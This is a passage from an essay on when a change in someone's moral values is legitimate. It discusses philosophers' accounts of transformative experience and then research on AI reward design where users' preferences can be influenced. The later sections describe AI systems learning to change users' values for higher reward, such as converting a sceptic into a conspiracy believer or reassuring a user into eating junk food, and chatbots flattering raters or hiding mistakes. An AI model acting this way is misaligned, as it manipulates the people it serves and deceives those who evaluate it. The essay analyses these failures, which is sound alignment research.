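The historical evidence has different problems. Kumar and Campbell describe periods in which people gained access to better information about some group and moral attitudes towards that group improved. But access to information doesn't always increase knowledge. The internet made a vast amount of science accessible, yet average scientific knowledge barely changed. National trends also don't show that the people who learned the facts were the people whose values changed. The order of events is often uncertain too. People who meet members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against them, but perhaps they were less prejudiced already and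 so more willing to meet them.

A third factor might also explain both trends. Rehren and Blunden imagine a researcher who finds more lung cancer among people who keep their phones in their breast pockets, and then notices that many of them do so because their other pockets are full of cigarettes. Prosperity could similarly explain both trends here, by making people more curious about strangers and more generous towards them. And if new facts did change people's values, they may have done so more through sympathy than through logic. Studies of contact between groups suggest that it works mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge.

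Rehren and Blunden accept that no past episode is likely to meet this demanding standard, because the measurements don't exist. The claim that argument has never changed a society is also causal, so supporting it would require the same missing measurements.

They also confine themselves to reasoning as a *direct* cause, where a great many people each think their way to a new view. A few people might instead do the reasoning while everyone else follows them out of admiration, conformity or respect for the law. That is a respectable way to acquire a belief if the followers are good at picking whom to follow, but it affects how much their agreement is worth. Suppose, as with Mara's year of reading, that one careful person's conversion has a likelihood ratio of 3. If three people reach the view independently, their ratios multiply. If one reaches it and two copy whatever she concludes, the copies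 add nothing:

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27, \qquad 3 \times 1 \times 1 = 3.$$

A country in which three-quarters of adults agree could therefore offer much less evidence than the number suggests.

### An experiment with lunch

Rehren and Blunden want moral reasoning to be studied outside the laboratory. One set of experiments has done this with Mara's question. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided the discussion groups of four large philosophy courses in California. For one week, some groups read and spent fifty minutes discussing a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. The other groups did the same with an article about giving to charity. The researchers then obtained records of 13,642 campus purchases that 495 of the students had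 made before and after.

Before the study, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer expected the class on meat to change what students ate, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but they reported eating about as much of it.

Schwitzgebel lost. After the class on meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the charity groups. These figures count only purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff meant to exclude snacks. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. A separate test with free $10 lunch vouchers found no difference between the conditions. In each, 10% of the students who used a voucher chose a meal without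 meat or fish, but few students used them.

In the earlier study, all the teachers who led the discussions of meat were vegetarians, and students could also watch a film with footage from factory farms. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested whether the effect depended on the teachers' diet or the film. This time most of the teachers ate meat, and only half the groups saw the film. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no detectable difference. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it hardly changed among students who hadn't taken the courses. Among students whose teachers were not vegetarians, it fell from 28% to 23%.

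The film may have had more effect on what students bought. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 21% among students who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who didn't. The drop among those who didn't see it was only just statistically significant, and the researchers had purchase records for just 113 of the students who took the classes.

These experiments show that a class can change behaviour, but not that the argument caused the change. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that emotion or social influence could also have had an effect, since students may have been upset by what they read or impressed by classmates who agreed with it. In the first experiment, students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought afterwards (a correlation of −0.13), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply accepted the conclusion and acted on it.

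The most useful comparison for a process test would be a group that read an equally polished article defending meat-eating, but no group did. If such an article would have raised meat purchases by seven points, the class would be a little like Mara's chatbot, able to move people in whichever direction the teacher chose. The charity groups' results are slight evidence that students don't simply follow the reading. Those groups read an article by Singer condemning spending on luxuries, and afterwards they were less inclined to give up luxuries than the students who had read about meat. Perhaps they found the argument weaker, or young Californians were more receptive to a case against eating meat than to one against buying luxuries.

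It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The first experiment found no sign that it faded over several weeks. In a similar study at Occidental College, economics students heard about the climate and health effects of meat. The share of their purchases that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, but it drifted back over the academic year, too soon to count as a change of values.

### Self-interest, safety and the spread of liberal values

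Many societies have become more liberal over the long run. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people have gradually come to see it. If so, the trend is evidence for liberal values.

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the worldwide drift towards liberalism without appealing to moral truth. On his account, many people favour liberal values because they stand to gain from them. As societies become richer, they also get better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathise with others. He argues that neither process tracks the truth, because evolution explains empathy as well. In his view, the drift therefore supports neither Huemer nor those who deny that there are moral truths.

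Cofnas thinks that people tend to enforce norms that serve what they see as their interests, and that a society's prevailing norms depend largely on the balance of power between factions. Norms that frustrate many people's natural impulses can still win, but they are less stable because they provoke resistance. A society that wanted its values to follow the better reasons might try to shield deliberation from this competition, but it can't do that for changes that have already happened.

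Self-interest explains some parts of the trend better than others. Religious minorities had an obvious interest in toleration. It is less clear who gained from laws that make slaughter less painful, since these cost money and benefit animals, which can't vote. To explain those laws, Cofnas would have to rely on empathy, where his argument is most open to challenge. Sinclair's point about torture applies here too, since empathy may be responding to what makes hurting an animal wrong. Prosperity might have changed people's values by allowing them to notice what already made it wrong.

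Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, finds a gap in the other half of the explanation. As his title suggests, the route from self-interest to liberal values may be rational. If morality is ultimately enlightened self-interest, then people who reached liberalism by working out what was good for them were tracking moral truth.

Most philosophers would need more persuading to accept that theory of morality. But even without it, an interest can be both a motive and a reason. An enslaved man had an obvious interest in thinking slavery wrong, and his suffering was also among the best reasons to think so. His owner had an interest in the opposite view. If abolition came about because people like the enslaved man gained power, a shift in power the other way would have made slavery look respectable, and we can learn little from the outcome alone. To learn more, we would have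 to know whether people with nothing to gain also changed their minds, and what they had seen or heard before they did.

### Incentives that make people look

In Mara's country, the price of meat substitutes fell. Someone there who ate beef every day would have had a strong motive not to think about slaughterhouses. Once she can afford to eat substitutes instead, she might watch a documentary she had avoided for years and decide that the killing is wrong. The lower price is no reason to think so, but it explains only why she watched. What she saw may explain why she changed her mind. Mara's job influenced her differently, because her pay and her friendships depended on what she concluded.

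The same likelihood ratios show how much this matters. Suppose that people who examine the question reach the new view at the rates used for Mara's year of reading, 60% if it is true and 20% if it is false. Let one incentive get 80% of people to examine the question, while the rest never think about it. Let another get 80% of people to adopt the conclusion outright, while the rest examine it for themselves. The ratios for someone who ends up with the new view are

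$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.2} = 3, \qquad \frac{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.1.$$

The incentive to examine the question leaves the ratio the same as if people had done so out of curiosity. The incentive to agree produces far more converts but removes nearly all of the ratio. So an incentive that only draws attention to a good reason does not discredit the change.

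Real incentives seldom draw attention evenly, which is the problem of the ten heads again. A company that sells meat substitutes may pay for a film about slaughterhouses, but it won't pay for one about hill farmers who would lose their living. But attention was also uneven before the price of substitutes fell, when appetite and the meat industry both encouraged people to look away. Cheap substitutes might give people their first fair look at the question, or might replace one bias with another.

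One way to tell is to ask what would have happened if the price had moved in the other direction. If beef had become very cheap, and people had then examined the question and found nothing wrong with eating it, the price would be determining their conclusions, not just prompting them to think about the question, however sincerely they did so.

The distinction is hard to apply to history. Rehren and Blunden quote the philosopher Agnes Tam, who thinks that British abolitionists succeeded by giving their compatriots compelling reasons to redefine British honour. Wanting to belong to an honourable nation is not evidence about slavery. If that wish led people to read accounts of the slave ships, their new conviction rested on what they had read. If it made opposition to slavery a mark of being properly British, they might have adopted any other view that marked them as British in the same way.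 Many people were probably moved in both ways, and we can't tell from a signature on an abolitionist petition what moved the signer.

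## What can a test of causes say about experiences that remake the person?

In the fifth version of Mara's story, she changed without anyone arguing with her. After six months of feeding animals, cleaning up after them and sitting up with the sick ones, she couldn't eat them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls changes of this kind *transformative experiences*. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) introduces them with an offer from Dracula. You must decide at midnight, once and for all, whether to become a vampire. The vampires you have talked to think the choice is easy. A friend who has already accepted says that the blood put him off at first, and that you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you are one, but he is sure you'll be very happy.

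On Paul's account, such an experience changes a person in two ways. It is *epistemically transformative* because it teaches her what something is like, which no description could do, just as no description could teach someone who has never seen colour what the sky looks like. It is also *personally transformative* because it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. A first taste of Vegemite is only epistemically transformative. Paul thinks the two kinds of change are connected in momentous cases, because learning what something is like often changes a person's preferences.

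Paul's main example from real life is having a child. People often try to decide by comparing the life they have with the life they would have as a parent. Paul says they can't make this comparison, because life as a parent is built around a bond they have never felt, and forming the bond may change what they want. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, add that this is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A gambler who doesn't know whether he will win still knows what winning would be worth to him, whereas a would-be parent can't accurately put a value on the outcome. She also never finds out everything she needed to know, because she will live only one of the two lives.

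### Neither reasoned nor manipulated

A friend could check the arguments from Mara's year of reading without sharing her history, but her months with the goats gave her no argument to pass on. A listener who has never kept goats might believe every word of her long description and remain unmoved, without making any mistake in reasoning.

They don't look much like the chatbot or the drug either, since nobody chose what the goats did in order to affect her, and she now has more to weigh. But six months of bottle-feeding will also have made her fond, tired and perhaps squeamish. The same mornings gave her the information and trained her feelings, and she can't relive them to get only the information.

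The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes replies from several philosophers who think people can know more in advance than Paul claims. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence about being a parent. Nomy Arpaly blames our "crappy" imaginations. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but anybody could have worked it out. Paul answers that a person who learned enough from raising a sibling had her transformative experience then. This answer preserves Paul's definition of transformative experience but makes it harder to say in advance whom the definition covers.

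This dispute matters less than it seems for judging a change of values. Suppose Mara had watched a perfectly accurate film of her next six months that included her feelings. She would have seen herself push away a plate of lamb, but she would still have had to decide whether her future self had learned something or gone soft, and by the standards she held while watching, the answer was that she had gone soft.

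### Asking before and asking afterwards

An endorsement test, which lets the person herself decide, doesn't break the tie. The earlier Mara lacks the experience and would judge it by the values it might change, while the later Mara's approval, as in the drug version, is partly a product of the change. Paul raises the same doubt about the vampires' testimony, since they have a reputation for being manipulative and the bite may have twisted what they want.

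In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man she had heard of who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. She wonders how we could assess whether he chose right, and who would be asking, who would be answering, and on whose behalf.

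Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. Imagine that a farm sanctuary offers a six-month job to 200 meat-eaters like Mara, and half accept. A year later, 92 of the 100 who went say they were right to go, and 94 of the 100 who refused say they were right to stay home. Perhaps nearly all of them chose well, because the people who accepted were the ones the job would suit.

To test that, the sanctuary recruits another 200 and draws lots to decide who goes. Suppose that the results are the same, with 92% of those who went glad of it and 94% of those who stayed glad of that. Because the lots made the two groups alike, we can estimate that 92% of all these people would be glad if sent and 94% would be glad if kept at home. The share who would be glad in both cases is then at least

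$$0.92 + 0.94 - 1 = 0.86.$$

At least 86% of them would approve of whichever thing happened to them, so we can't use their approval to judge which was better. The sanctuary could truthfully advertise that 92% of its workers have no regrets, but a rival employer who had persuaded them all to stay at their desks could say the same.

### Harman on being glad

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines why this sort of approval is so persuasive. People rely on it constantly, and often they are right to. Harman was unsure whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. But a fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love it and be glad she had it, and almost everybody thinks she should wait.

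Harman denies that the girl's later gladness would be a mistake caused by love clouding her judgement. A mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that has her child in it. Harman instead rejects a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and don't expect to be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. The equivalent principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love and what you have become. The mother's preference rests on her love for a child whom the fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have.

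Harman applies the same diagnosis to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby because they expect to be glad later. That example is more contested because she assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which many disability advocates deny.

Things will go better if the paper gets written, which is both why she should work on it and why she would be glad she did. The two usually share an explanation like this, so expecting to be glad is normally a good reason for a choice. Harman lists some exceptions, where the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

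The last two apply to Mara, who is attached to particular goats and can hardly imagine being the woman who would have eaten them. So her gladness is weak evidence that she was right to go, and even weaker evidence that her new view of meat is correct.

Measuring how glad people are would not help. Harman imagines a woman with four children who is only just coping and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with her prudence. Comparing the strength of these feelings would therefore favour having the child, which is the worse choice.

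### Revealed or replaced?

Even a proper experiment can fail in the way testimony does when an experience remakes the person. In *Transformative Treatments*, Paul and Healy imagine psychologists randomly assigning undergraduates to a control group or to a bite from the laboratory's vampire. Few of the students wanted to be vampires beforehand. Afterwards, everyone who was bitten reports a richer life and new sensory pleasures, and none of them wants to go back. The bite replaced their human preferences with a vampire's, so it would be absurd to conclude that it had satisfied a desire they had always had.

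We know this only because we know what vampire bites do. Paul and Healy's second case is closer to real research, because social scientists have studied since the early 1980s whether learning economics makes people selfish. Suppose researchers randomly assign students to an introductory course, and many of those who take it become more selfish. In exit interviews, they say their earlier decisions were irrational and that they would never return to them. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have given them the tools to make choices they had always wanted to make, in which case it *revealed* a preference instead of replacing one. We would judge the teacher very differently in each case, but both explanations predict the same results. Measuring selfishness beforehand and comparing students who started out alike would make the estimate of the course's effect more precise, but it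 wouldn't show how the course changed them. The students' own accounts wouldn't settle the question either, because an indoctrinated student would also say her earlier decisions were irrational.

Paul and Healy also argue that if a treatment replaces people's preferences, the control group is no longer a proper comparison. This seems too strong if we only want to know what the treatment does to people. The untreated students still show what the treated ones would have been like without the course. It is harder to tell a revealed preference from a replaced one, and this problem arises for Mara too. She may say that the animals showed her what she had cared about all along, but someone they had changed completely might say the same.

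We could get some evidence by randomly sending half of a group of people like Mara to work at a sanctuary and the other half to work at a slaughterhouse. If nearly everyone from the sanctuary came back opposed to eating meat, and nearly everyone from the slaughterhouse came back more comfortable with it, at least one of the jobs must have done more than uncover a settled view that these people already held, though the experiment wouldn't show which.

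### Consent, small steps and a way back

If nobody can judge in advance who a person will become, perhaps we can still judge how they chose the experience that changes them. Paul suggests that people choose transformative experiences for the sake of *revelation*, to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. A process test based on this idea would require the person to consent to the experience, but not to approve of the result. Many people take a job abroad in this way. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that curiosity seems a poor reason for having a child, who has interests of its own, and that curiosity can't decide between two experiences that would each be a revelation. The test is also too easy for a value to pass. Mara could take the drug purely to discover what it is like to think that eating animals is wrong, and her consent would be as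 good as if she had gone to the sanctuary.

Ullmann-Margalit thought standard theories of rational choice don't work for decisions that change the core of a person, because such a decision may change the values used to make it. She recommended acting *reasonably* instead, by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way out. A couple unsure about marriage, for example, might live together first. A process test based on her advice would ask how gradual the change was and whether the person could have turned back.

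Sebo and Paul give a reason to doubt that trial runs are as safe as they sound. They consider an effective altruist, someone committed to using evidence to do as much good as possible, who might go into banking to give away most of her pay. She could try a summer internship first. But if the internship is immersive enough to show her how banking changes people, it may already be changing her. If she finishes it believing she needs to keep more of her pay than she had thought, she may have learned something about the demands of the job, or she may be rationalising her new colleagues' habits.

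Being able to turn back has a related weakness, since it helps only someone who still wants to, and none of Paul and Healy's vampires did. Small steps can make this worse, because the person may never face a change that looks large enough to refuse. Long relationships often change people this way. One coffee or dinner together doesn't transform either person, but after thirty years both may want things they couldn't have imagined wanting.

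### Callard on reasons grasped in part

Agnes Callard's theory gives the person a more active role than consenting and staying ready to leave. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) starts from a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values a person already has, she has only worked out what she was committed to. If it doesn't, it came from outside or by accident, so she has changed but hasn't changed *herself*. Endorsing the value doesn't solve the problem, because someone may conclude that, given her other values, she ought to care about politics, and still not care about it.

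Callard's answer is *aspiration*, the work of acquiring a value that one so far grasps only in part. A person who wants to appreciate wine can't yet say what there is to appreciate. She has what Callard calls a *proleptic reason*, part of which appeals to her now, and the rest of which she will fully see only once she has the value. So she takes classes, copies people who know more, and practises before she knows what getting it right means. She measures herself against the person she is trying to become. Ammann cites aspiration as one way values change.

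This explains how a change can be a person's own doing even though she couldn't have justified it at the start. It also explains why a good teacher's influence need not worry us, since the teacher helps with work the student is doing herself. To build a process test on this idea, we would ask whether the person was trying to see something and felt that she didn't see it yet.

A new recruit to a cult may also be aspiring in Callard's sense. She senses that the older members see something she doesn't, so she repeats the exercises and takes her doubts as a sign that she has further to go. If the person she is becoming sets the standard, the cult is setting it, because the cult is shaping that person. Callard admits that aspirants give up known goods for something that may turn out not to be good. She describes aspiration as learning about value, but the effort may feel the same from the inside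 when there is nothing to learn.

### Pettigrew's committee of selves

Richard Pettigrew lets the earlier and later selves share the decision. On his account, a person estimates how each option would change her preferences, partly from what has happened to other people, and then combines the values of her past, present and possible future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose that before she goes, Mara rates six months with animals at 3 out of 10 and staying at home at 7. If she went, she would come to rate going at 9. If she stayed, she would still rate staying at 7. Ignoring her past selves and giving her later self a weight of *w*, going scores

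$$3(1-w) + 9w = 3 + 6w,$$

while staying scores 7 whatever the weight. Going wins only if *w* is more than two-thirds.

It is hard to say how much weight a person should give to their present and future selves. A post on OUPblog shows that giving all the weight to either one causes problems. If only present values count, a young fan of Disney World should pay a lot for a pass that becomes valid when he is eighty. A left-winger who expects to move to the right should write an unchangeable will that suits his future views, even though he abhors them now, if only future values count. A person could give less weight to future selves the more they differ from the present one, but might then never choose anything that would greatly change their values, even for the better.

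Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future self like a stranger on a committee. It is also unclear whether the later Mara's 9 measures the same thing as the earlier Mara's 3, though Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales. For a process test, the most awkward question is which future selves to count. A Mara who had taken the drug would also rate her new life at 9. If her rating counts as much as that of the Mara who worked with animals, the method ignores the difference that a process test is meant to detect. If it counts less, somebody must already have judged the drug to be a worse cause than working with the goats.

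### What to ask about Mara's six months

Paul would want to know whether Mara went willingly, aware that the job might change what she cared about. Ullmann-Margalit would ask whether she began with a few weekends and whether she kept her old job open. Callard would say the change was largely Mara's own achievement if she went because she suspected she was missing something about animals and worked at seeing it, but that it was something that happened to her if she only needed the wages. Pettigrew would ask how much weight Mara should have given to the values she held when she still enjoyed lamb, compared with those she might come to hold.

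Mara could give the best possible answer to every one of these questions even if she had spent the six months in a slaughterhouse. Suppose she believed meat-eaters should know what their dinners involve, tried a few shifts first, could have left at any time, and asked the older workers to help her see the job as they did. She came out thinking that killing animals for food is perfectly acceptable. Her consent, caution and effort would be good evidence that nobody had imposed this view on her. The woman from the sanctuary disagrees with her about meat, but has equally good evidence that nobody imposed her own view.

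To find out more, we would have to ask what each change depended on. The drug would have worked on Mara whatever animals were like. The sanctuary presumably wouldn't have, since unresponsive goats would have made less of an impression on her. But people also grow fond of things that feel nothing, such as boats, and being changed by a goat's big eyes is different from being changed by its fear. It would help to know whether six months with bad-tempered turkeys would have had the same effect on her, and whether the slaughterhouse workers had stopped noticing the animals' distress or had looked closely and concluded that there was less of it than they had expected.

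## Can a rule about causes be written for an AI system?

Suppose the company behind Mara's chatbot wanted it to stop changing people's values in bad ways. Telling it to avoid bad influence wouldn't be enough, because developers train such systems to raise a score, and someone has to define what counts toward it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining that score for people whose preferences can change.

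In their first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though this would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

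In their model, the world is in some state *s* and the person is in a *cognitive state* θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things. When the system takes an action *a*, two things happen. The person gives the result a score, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, which depends on her cognitive state, and the action may change both the world and that state:

$$(s,\theta) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (s',\theta').$$

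Standard models have a single scoring function. When values can change, the same person can score the same action differently at different times, and nothing in the model determines which score to use.

A system influences someone, on this account, if her cognitive state develops differently from how it would have developed without the system. Let π be the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. Over *H* steps, there is influence if

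$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This definition is very broad. Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as values, so a chatbot that told Mara that sausages cause cancer would have influenced her even if her values stayed the same. The definition also doesn't distinguish between means of influence, so a good tutor and a drug would both count.

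### When converting Bob pays

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some or leave him alone. He rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. But a single exposure turns him into a believer, who rates every further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original ratings.

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time. Over *H* steps, the totals are

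$$\text{always show: } -100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200, \qquad \text{never show: } 10H.$$

Showing Bob the theories earns 0 over two steps and 100 over three, while leaving him alone earns 20 over two steps and 30 over three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and he will be delighted at every step after the first.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for changes that can't be reversed. If a changed person would be easier to please in the long run than the original person could ever be, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing them. Recommendation systems that add up clicks have this sort of objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

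Making the system short-sighted removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will serve it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

### Eight ways to decide whose score counts

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
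|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please, so Bob becomes a believer |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Permits any influence that ends in approval, and converts Bob even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in what they first wanted, and can leave them miserable later |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person's as they would have been without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that, and can still push them |
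| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A single evaluation that the designers consider correct | Requires designers to know which one is correct, and can push the person away from it |
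| Unambiguous desirability | That of every self the person could become | Lets one dissenting self block nearly everything |

Initial reward and final reward are both endorsement tests, the first applied beforehand and the second afterwards. Chatbot training has often resembled final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it. Flattering the raters or hiding a mistake from them can therefore raise the score, just as a better answer can.

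*Natural-shifts reward* looks like an attractive compromise. It lets people's preferences develop but doesn't let the system profit from steering them. At each step, it averages over the selves the person might have been by then if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probability:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

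For Bob, this works. Without the system he would have remained a sceptic, and the sceptic wants it to leave him alone.

Judging a system by what its user would have wanted without it works less well for Charlie, another of Carroll and colleagues' invented users. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wishes he drank two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Without the system, he would go on wanting two, so the system does best by this standard if it frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. He is then anxious and still missing his target, and his score for his own situation falls from −1 to −5.

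Whoever writes the rule also has to define "without the system". If Mara hadn't talked to the chatbot in the evenings, she might have spent them on a social media site that was optimising her in some other way. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the equivalent of doing nothing, but acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

*Constrained real-time reward* deals with Charlie's case by forbidding the system to influence people at all. The system may please people as they are at each moment, but only if their cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without it. An AI tutor that spent a year taking Mara through the best books on both sides would break this rule, just as it would if it drugged her. The only causal fact that matters under the rule is whether the system contributed to the change. Tutoring and therapy chatbots exist to change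 people, so they could hardly operate under it.

*Unambiguous desirability* permits influence if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own lights, as if the system had done nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where EU is the expected total score. Among the policies that pass, the designers choose one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Bob is safe under this rule, because his sceptical self vetoes every exposure. Carroll and colleagues add that if nothing except inaction passes, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

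The word "every" causes the problem, because the reachable selves include any that the system could create. If Mara's chatbot could turn her into someone who hated all advice about food, that possible Mara could veto a recipe that the real Mara would enjoy. A more persuasive system can create more selves, so more selves could veto what it does. Extra caution about persuasive systems may be welcome, but here it depends on the objections of people who may never exist.

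### The same numbers can describe corruption or improvement

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. One nudge energises her, and she then rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. She now also wants the trainer to nudge her on days when she is tired and won't want it.

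Diana's scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would welcome a trainer that nudged Diana, and hardly anyone would want a system that converted Bob, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. If a system might encounter either case, any such rule will give what most people consider the wrong answer in one of them.

The obvious remedy is for designers to add whatever the model leaves out that makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice, especially in the form of scores.

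The model leaves out what a process test would examine. It records that an action changed Bob, but not whether the action gave him evidence, frightened him or wore him down. It also can't represent whether the theories would have convinced him equally well if they were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. Most of the eight objectives are endorsement tests that differ in whose endorsement they use. So the example shows that nobody can recover a process test from people's scores before and after a change. A formal process test may still be possible, but it would need information about how the change happened.

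Carroll and colleagues suggest that people could score the transitions between their own cognitive states, which would let them express the "preference-change preferences" that Franklin and colleagues described. These scores would separate Diana's case from Bob's, since Diana may have said on Sunday that she wanted someone to get her off the couch, while Bob would have said that nobody should ever turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They would help less with Mara's six months among the animals, which she couldn't properly evaluate until she had lived through them.

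### Taking away the reason to steer

Another approach tries to ensure that the system gains nothing by changing people's values, without deciding which changes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a version of it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call parts of the world *delicate* if a system should not use them as a means to an end. A person's values are a natural example.

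Mara's chatbot can raise her rating of a conversation by saying something useful or by changing her values so that she likes what it says. A path-specific objective counts only the part of the rating that comes about in the first way. To calculate that part, the designers need a causal model of how messages affect values and how values affect ratings. They then work out how Mara would have rated the message if her values had developed without the chatbot's influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore list this work as an example of natural-shifts reward.

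Such a system has no incentive to change Mara's values, but it may change them anyway. If the most useful messages about dinner also make her care less about animals, the objective does not penalize those messages. The approach therefore relies on accidental effects being fairly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world *stable* when this is true. Carroll and colleagues say their simulated recommendation system shows that many real settings may not be stable.

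Armstrong, Leike and colleagues looked at a system that has to find out what people want while it is already acting for them. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), they point out that it could steer its lessons towards goals that are easy to achieve. Imagine an assistant that thinks there is a 70% chance that Mara wants recipes with meat. If it simply asks her, it will end up certain of one answer or the other, but on average its confidence stays where it started:

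$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

Now suppose the assistant first shows her a film about slaughterhouses, and expects only a 20% chance that she will then ask for meat. The average falls to 0.2, so the assistant has partly chosen what it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if no choice of actions can shift this average. They call it *uninfluenceable* if it works only by discovering facts about the world that the system can't alter. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

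The mathematics keeps the assistant from tampering with such a fact, but the designers would still have to choose which fact to use for Mara. They could choose what she wanted on the day she installed the assistant, but then it would go on serving those wants after a year of reading had changed her mind. They could instead choose what she would have come to want without the assistant, which brings back the problem of saying what that means.

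There may also be no settled preference to discover. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research suggesting that people often construct preferences when asked for them. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people thought better of a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. An assistant that asks Mara about "steak" may get a different answer than one that asks about "eating cows". Neither wording is a trick, and there may be no neutral one.

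Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers may help with Diana's case, since a nudge that overrides her wish to stay on the couch could serve her commitment to staying fit. Bob presumably has no commitment that conspiracy theories would serve. But the layers are less helpful when abstract values themselves change. If Mara comes to value animals differently, she has no higher layer by which to judge the change.

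*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population. It examines how the strength of a system's alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the networks that connect them. One concern is that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer, even though social norms keep changing. An assistant that follows Mara's past preferences slightly too closely is a nuisance, but millions of such assistants might slow changes in the views of a whole society.

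### A process test applied to real conversations

In a less mathematical approach, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group wrote a long set of instructions and had a language model apply them to real chatbot conversations. *Who's in Charge?* reports the results for 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding. A larger one rated the rest, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

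The instructions treat values as something each person has to discover for herself. In the study's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Her judgement becomes inauthentic if a chatbot pressures her into putting the economy before the environment or the reverse, so nobody has to decide whether the forest should stay to tell whether her judgement is authentic.

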